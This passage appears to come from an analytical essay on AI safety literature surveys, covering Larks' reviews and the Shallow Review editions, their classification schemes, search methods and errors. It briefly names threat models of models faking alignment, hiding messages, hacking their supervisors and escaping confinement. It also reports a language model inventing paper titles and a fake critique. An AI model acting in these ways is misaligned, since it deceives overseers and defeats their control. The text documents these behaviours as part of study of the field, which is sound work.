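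Larks considered several ways to reassure donors about secret research. Donors could trust researchers of impeccable morals whose moral code they understood, but Larks did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Employees might expose wrongdoing without leaking dangerous results. The most workable suggestion was for large donors to read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks had not heard of MIRI doing this, but allowed that it might be.

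Relying on large donors would let a few people decide for everyone. Larks warned in 2017 against letting the field depend on a single grantmaker, however good. The new state laws will help outside reviewers only a little. They will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but Bot Mutiny notes that New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Staying silent about weak papers

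Larks complained that many papers on AI safety amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at filtering them out. Most researchers respond by ignoring such work, which takes little effort and offends nobody. Larks called this a "conspiracy of silence" and thought it harmful, because weak papers can use up scarce funding and put off good researchers, and each reader has to discover separately that a paper is poor. Several times, Larks had learned only by chance of persuasive criticism of work that had seemed good.

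Larks mostly kept silent anyway, disliking to act alone and, by the later editions, admitting an aversion to conflict. The silence is understandable, since Larks relied on the same organisations for financial data, but it makes the reviews less useful because readers cannot tell whether Larks overlooked a missing paper, ran out of time or thought it worthless.

### The Bay Area exchange

Much of the field works in or near Berkeley and San Francisco. Larks described the area as extremely expensive and socially dysfunctional, and thought some funders favoured it out of habit. For both reasons, Larks mildly preferred projects elsewhere.

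A commenter on the 2021 edition suggested testing this by comparing similar organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London. The commenter argued that people had moved between these groups often enough to make the comparison meaningful, and added that the Bay Area has by far the world's best record of producing technology companies. Larks replied that the sample was small and messy, and that location hardly matters once you can examine an organisation's work directly. Larks also thought, without having checked, that more of the past donations had gone to groups in the Bay Area than outside it. The commenter mostly agreed, but asked how much five years of evidence should change expectations of a new Bay Area organisation.

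That question shows a weakness in the preference, because location is most informative about new groups, and Larks generally left those to donors who knew them personally. The point about funders' habits still holds, because a project that others overlook may make better use of a donation even if the Bay Area produces better research on average.

### What changed over the years

Larks carried most of these passages over with small edits, but a few of the edits changed the substance.

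| Subject | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy papers | Helpful in the past, less so recently (2018) | Many add little, and people would probably write them anyway (2019) |
| Near-term issues | Not worth funding without a direct link to advanced AI (2018) | Could lead to useful institutions, but Larks remains sceptical (2021) |
| Papers behind paywalls | Authors gain a little prestige at the cost of readers (2018) | A much less important issue than secrecy (2020) |
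| Criticising weak work | Cites two cases where open criticism seemed right in hindsight (2018) | Drops both cases and admits to avoiding conflict (2019) |
| Bay Area | Credits it with good computer science universities nearby (2020) | Drops the credit and complains of "cult-like" groups (2021) |

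## How the shallow reviews collect and classify research, and where they err

### An agenda is a messy unit

Leech's team sorts research by agenda, so it has to decide where one agenda stops and the next begins, whereas Larks could file a paper under its first author's organisation. In the 2024 edition, Leech (technicalities on LessWrong) and colleagues called the agenda "an odd unit", because an agenda can be larger than one team and a researcher can work on several agendas. They also warned that sorting by agenda leaves out exploratory work and anything else without a manifesto. In 2025 Arb Research still described the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "messy".

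The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears four times in the 2025 edition, under OpenAI, under work on models' characters, under emergent misalignment (when training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave generally) and under comparisons of models before and after further training. In 2023 Gavin Leech and Stag tried to give each piece of work a single place. By 2024 so much of the best work had ended up under "miscellaneous" that the authors suspected their categories were wrong, or that a tree of headings was the wrong structure. They kept the tree in 2025 but let papers and people appear under several headings.

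A research agenda can also continue after its team is dissolved. The 2024 list of dead projects included the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team", and a commenter objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team as well as the name. An author replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing the work, and the commenter accepted this. A survey sorted by organisation would have recorded the team's closure, which would matter to job-seekers.

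### The unlearning entry, field by field

The 2025 entry "Capability removal: unlearning" begins with a definition and a theory of change. Arb Research describe both erasing dangerous knowledge after training and intervening during training so that the model never learns it, even if some of it gets past the filters on the training data. They also suggest that researchers could try removing tendencies such as deception or spite.

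The next two fields come from a grid by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. "General approach" describes the kind of work. Engineering means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside the model. The reviewers added maths and philosophy, which provide concepts for the other approaches. They label unlearning "cognitive / engineering".

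"Target case" is how hard the researchers assume alignment to be. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful to its real reasoning, and models can't easily deceive people without practice. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, hide messages in their outputs and fake good behaviour from the start. The pessimistic case is anything in between, and unlearning has this label.

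The reviews haven't used these labels consistently, though. Ngo called the easiest case "average", and the reviewers renamed it "optimistic". The 2025 methods section defines only the optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases, but several entries are still labeled "average". One is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. The 2024 edition labeled it "pessimistic", and a reader can't tell whether the reviewers changed their assessment or only the term.

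The "orthodox" problems come from a list of 13 that the researcher known as davidad published in August 2023. They are the core difficulties of alignment according to one school of thought. The reviewers guess which ones an agenda would help with if it succeeded, and give unlearning three:

- a superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it
- a confined AI could smuggle itself out
- humanlike minds are not necessarily safe

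Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, lists 29 agendas as addressing goals that fail to carry over to new situations, but only six as addressing the difficulty of building an AI that accepts correction. It lists none for the problem that a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. This is weak evidence of a gap in the field, because the authors had excluded that problem from their scope in 2024.

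These labels are also less reliable than they look. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agents, corrected the entry on his own research in the comments on the 2024 edition, which was written by technicalities and colleagues. He rejected the orthodox problem listed for his work, changed the target case from worst to pessimistic, and replaced the estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs with 2. The authors made changes in response, but most entries have had no such public check.

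The remaining fields give names, funders, staff, critiques and outputs. The funders of unlearning include Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, and companies such as Google. The staff estimate is 10 to 50 FTEs, which could mean one small team or a substantial research field. Of the 18 outputs, one is a software framework, five are mostly black-box (treating the model as a sealed unit), eight are mostly white-box (working on its internals) and four change the original training. Arb Research nevertheless file the whole agenda under black-box safety.

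The critiques field lists only one paper, but the outputs include *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. A newcomer who read only the critiques would miss these two papers, whose titles cast doubt on unlearning. The reviewers admit that their coverage of critiques is "likely severely lacking".

### What changed between editions

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
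| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Time per entry | Not stated | About one hour | About two hours |
| Test for inclusion | Leech had heard of it and someone was recently working on it | It seemed relevant to the authors ("vibes") | Systematic searches, then the team's judgement |
| Main headings | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Make AI solve it; Theory; Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Safety by design; Make AI solve it; Theory; Miscellaneous | Labs; Black-box safety; White-box safety; Safety by construction; Make AI solve it; Theory; Multi-agent first; Evals |
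| Funding | "Resources" for most entries | Publicly announced funding | No systematic figures |

The first two editions separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them. This distinction was hard to apply because, as technicalities and colleagues acknowledged, many researchers study a model's internals in order to control it. The 2025 edition instead divides work mainly by whether researchers look inside the model. That is easier to judge, although unlearning still fits in both categories. The change also makes it harder to follow a line of work from one year to the next, and Arb Research expect to revise the categories again.

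The authors hoped in 2024 to show funders which work already had money, but found this hard. One reason is visible in the 2023 edition, where Gavin Leech and Stag listed the $5.3 million budget of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, in two entries, so anyone adding up the column would count it twice. In 2024 the figure for several large agendas was "N/A" followed by a guess such as "Millions?". The 2025 edition dropped most of the figures, which was reasonable but makes it less useful to donors. It still gives a few, including $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety.

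The 2023 edition also had a field for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, including trustworthy leadership and operational security. Leech left them unscored to remind readers how little groups know about one another. The authors dropped the field in 2024, saying they had made their point.

Leech also published the 2025 editorial separately, as "AI in 2025: gestalt", on 7 December 2025, ten days before the review. Both earlier editions open with an editorial, but this one grew to about 6,000 words. It received 248 points on LessWrong, against 191 for the review.

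### Why more links do not mean a bigger field

The number of links rose from 300 to 800 in a year, which Arb Research explain by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have raised the count to about 360. The other 440 links would have to come from wider searching, longer lists or researchers publishing more each.

Duplicates also add to the count. The entry on capability evaluations, which test what models can do, has 34 outputs, but two appear twice. Other papers appear under several agendas, and it is unclear whether the total of 800 counts each paper once.

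One commenter told the authors not to publish the 2024 review because its length would fool people into thinking there had been lots of progress. The authors disagreed but printed the objection near the top, with a warning that "activity is not the same as progress".

### How the team built the 2025 list

For the 2025 edition, the team worked roughly as follows.

1. They collected about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to gather more. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and took all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post filed under AI, four other people's lists of links, some conference pages and a year of Twitter.
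2. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links for relevance and assigned the rest provisionally to agendas.
3. The model's work had "systematic omissions", so the team went through all the filtered links by hand and reclassified them.
4. Team members divided about 70 agendas among themselves, splitting and merging some as they wrote.
5. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. The team then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best.

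The manual pass covered only the links the model let through. The team set the filter conservatively and added many links themselves, but they could easily have missed a paper that the model wrongly discarded. They published their code and 3,300 candidate links, so an outsider could measure how often this happened.

Arb Research give different totals in different parts of the post, probably because they wrote those parts at different stages. They say they collected more than 2,000, more than 3,000 or 3,300 links, and kept about 700 or about 800. The share they kept is between about a fifth and two-fifths, depending on the figures used.

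The team also asked a language model to revise the categories to fit the papers, and tried automated clustering, which groups papers by similarity. They rejected the results as not very good. They are considering more advanced methods, and newer models may do better.

Outside review also introduces bias, because the people who know a subject best often have work on the list. Filip Sondej, one of more than 30 people thanked for help, co-wrote three of the 18 unlearning outputs. Asking such people is a good way to find missing papers, but agendas whose members reply will probably get better coverage.

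### Invented titles and wrong authors

The 2025 edition's most embarrassing errors were in its entry on AE Studio, a company that funds its own alignment research. A commenter, apparently from the company, wrote that the entry's three links went to real work but that all three titles were invented, including "Learning Representations of Alignment". The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a link that contained the obvious placeholder "example-critique". The commenter blamed a language model and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

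Arb Research have since corrected the entry. It now has the three real papers that the commenter named, and the critiques field is empty.

Another reader asked how much AI had helped to write the post. A team member replied, "The review was written entirely by us", and pointed to the methods section, which says the team gave language models one simple task at a time, including extracting details of papers and doing the final formatting, and "closely watched and reviewed" the results. Correct links with false titles look like extraction errors. The critique is harder to explain this way, because there was no page to extract it from. The team may well have written all the descriptions themselves, but a model almost certainly wrote some of the text around them, and nobody had clicked the link to the critique.

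The commenter was right to worry about other entries. "Synthetic data for alignment" lists Said Boulite as first author of a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave mildly in training so that it behaves better later), but elsewhere the review lists Nevan Wichers as first author of the same title. The entry also credits a paper on unsupervised elicitation to Haotian Jiang, while another entry credits what appears to be the same paper to Jiaxin Wen. Wichers and Wen are both in the synthetic data entry's own list of researchers. None of the eight people on that list is named as an author beside any of the entry's outputs, so more of the credits are probably wrong. These errors were still there in July 2026.

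### Omissions and copied mistakes

Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The 2023 edition listed this work, with an estimated staff of one, but the 2024 edition left it out. Byrnes pointed this out in a comment, adding "you can't cover everything", and one of the authors restored the section. The author gave no reason for the omission, which is odd because the authors had started from the previous year's list.

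Starting from an old list can also preserve its mistakes. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* cited a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of a plan for formally verified AI. A reader pointed out that the comment was a summary of the plan. Soares had described his comment as an attempt to "regurgitate the idea". The 2024 review cited it as a critique again, and a reader had to repeat the correction.

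Corrections do not always reach every copy of a review. The 2023 edition wrongly listed Victor Levoso, an independent researcher, as having received a grant from the funder Lightspeed. The LessWrong text by Gavin Leech and Stag no longer has the entry, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still lists $86,000 for Levoso.

The method causes other omissions. Arb Research try to include early, unclear work but admit that "in general we fail", and they mostly find problems that someone can already write a paper about. They use only public information. The keyword search can also miss relevant papers that use different terms. One reader argued in 2023 that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter is being done under other names, such as control theory. The 2025 search would include such a paper only if its author was among the 120 researchers or someone on the team happened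 to know of it.

LessWrong's annual review, which selects about fifty posts that have lasted well, has produced little criticism of the shallow reviews. The 2023 shallow review became eligible at the end of 2024. One reader's short review called it "solid and comprehensive", and the person who added it to the site's curated list wanted such posts every few months. The useful corrections came mainly from researchers who read the entries on their own work.

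A commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* proposed an "extremely opinionated" survey that would choose a single view of the field and set out the assumptions each agenda depends on. Another said they would have considered writing it if the shallow review had not existed. A third had written detailed opinions of other people's agendas about three times, taking roughly 100 hours each time. At that rate, covering 70 agendas would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

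### Keeping the list current

The authors have good reason to doubt that a handmade list can last, since at 20% a year the field would double in about four years. Sorting thousands of candidate links is probably harder than writing the entries, which takes only 140 hours at two hours for each of 70 agendas. Automation has so far been least reliable at sorting.

Readers have suggested alternatives since the first edition. In 2023 one proposed a community wiki in which researchers would describe their own work, but noted that it would need a way to keep out illegitimate entries. In 2024 another wanted a "living document" on GitHub, where anyone could propose changes. A third had warned that the list would now be "subject to optimization pressure", presumably because people benefit from appearing on it. A continuously updated version would give them more chances to push to be included.

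The team was considering a real-time version of the review, and part of what it would need already exists. The 2025 data and code are on GitHub, and Ozzie Gooen and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built a website where readers can browse by agenda or by problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), for instance, is a separate page for research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, so the team could update it without republishing the whole review. In February 2026 the website still had the 2025 edition, and the real-time version does not seem to have appeared since.
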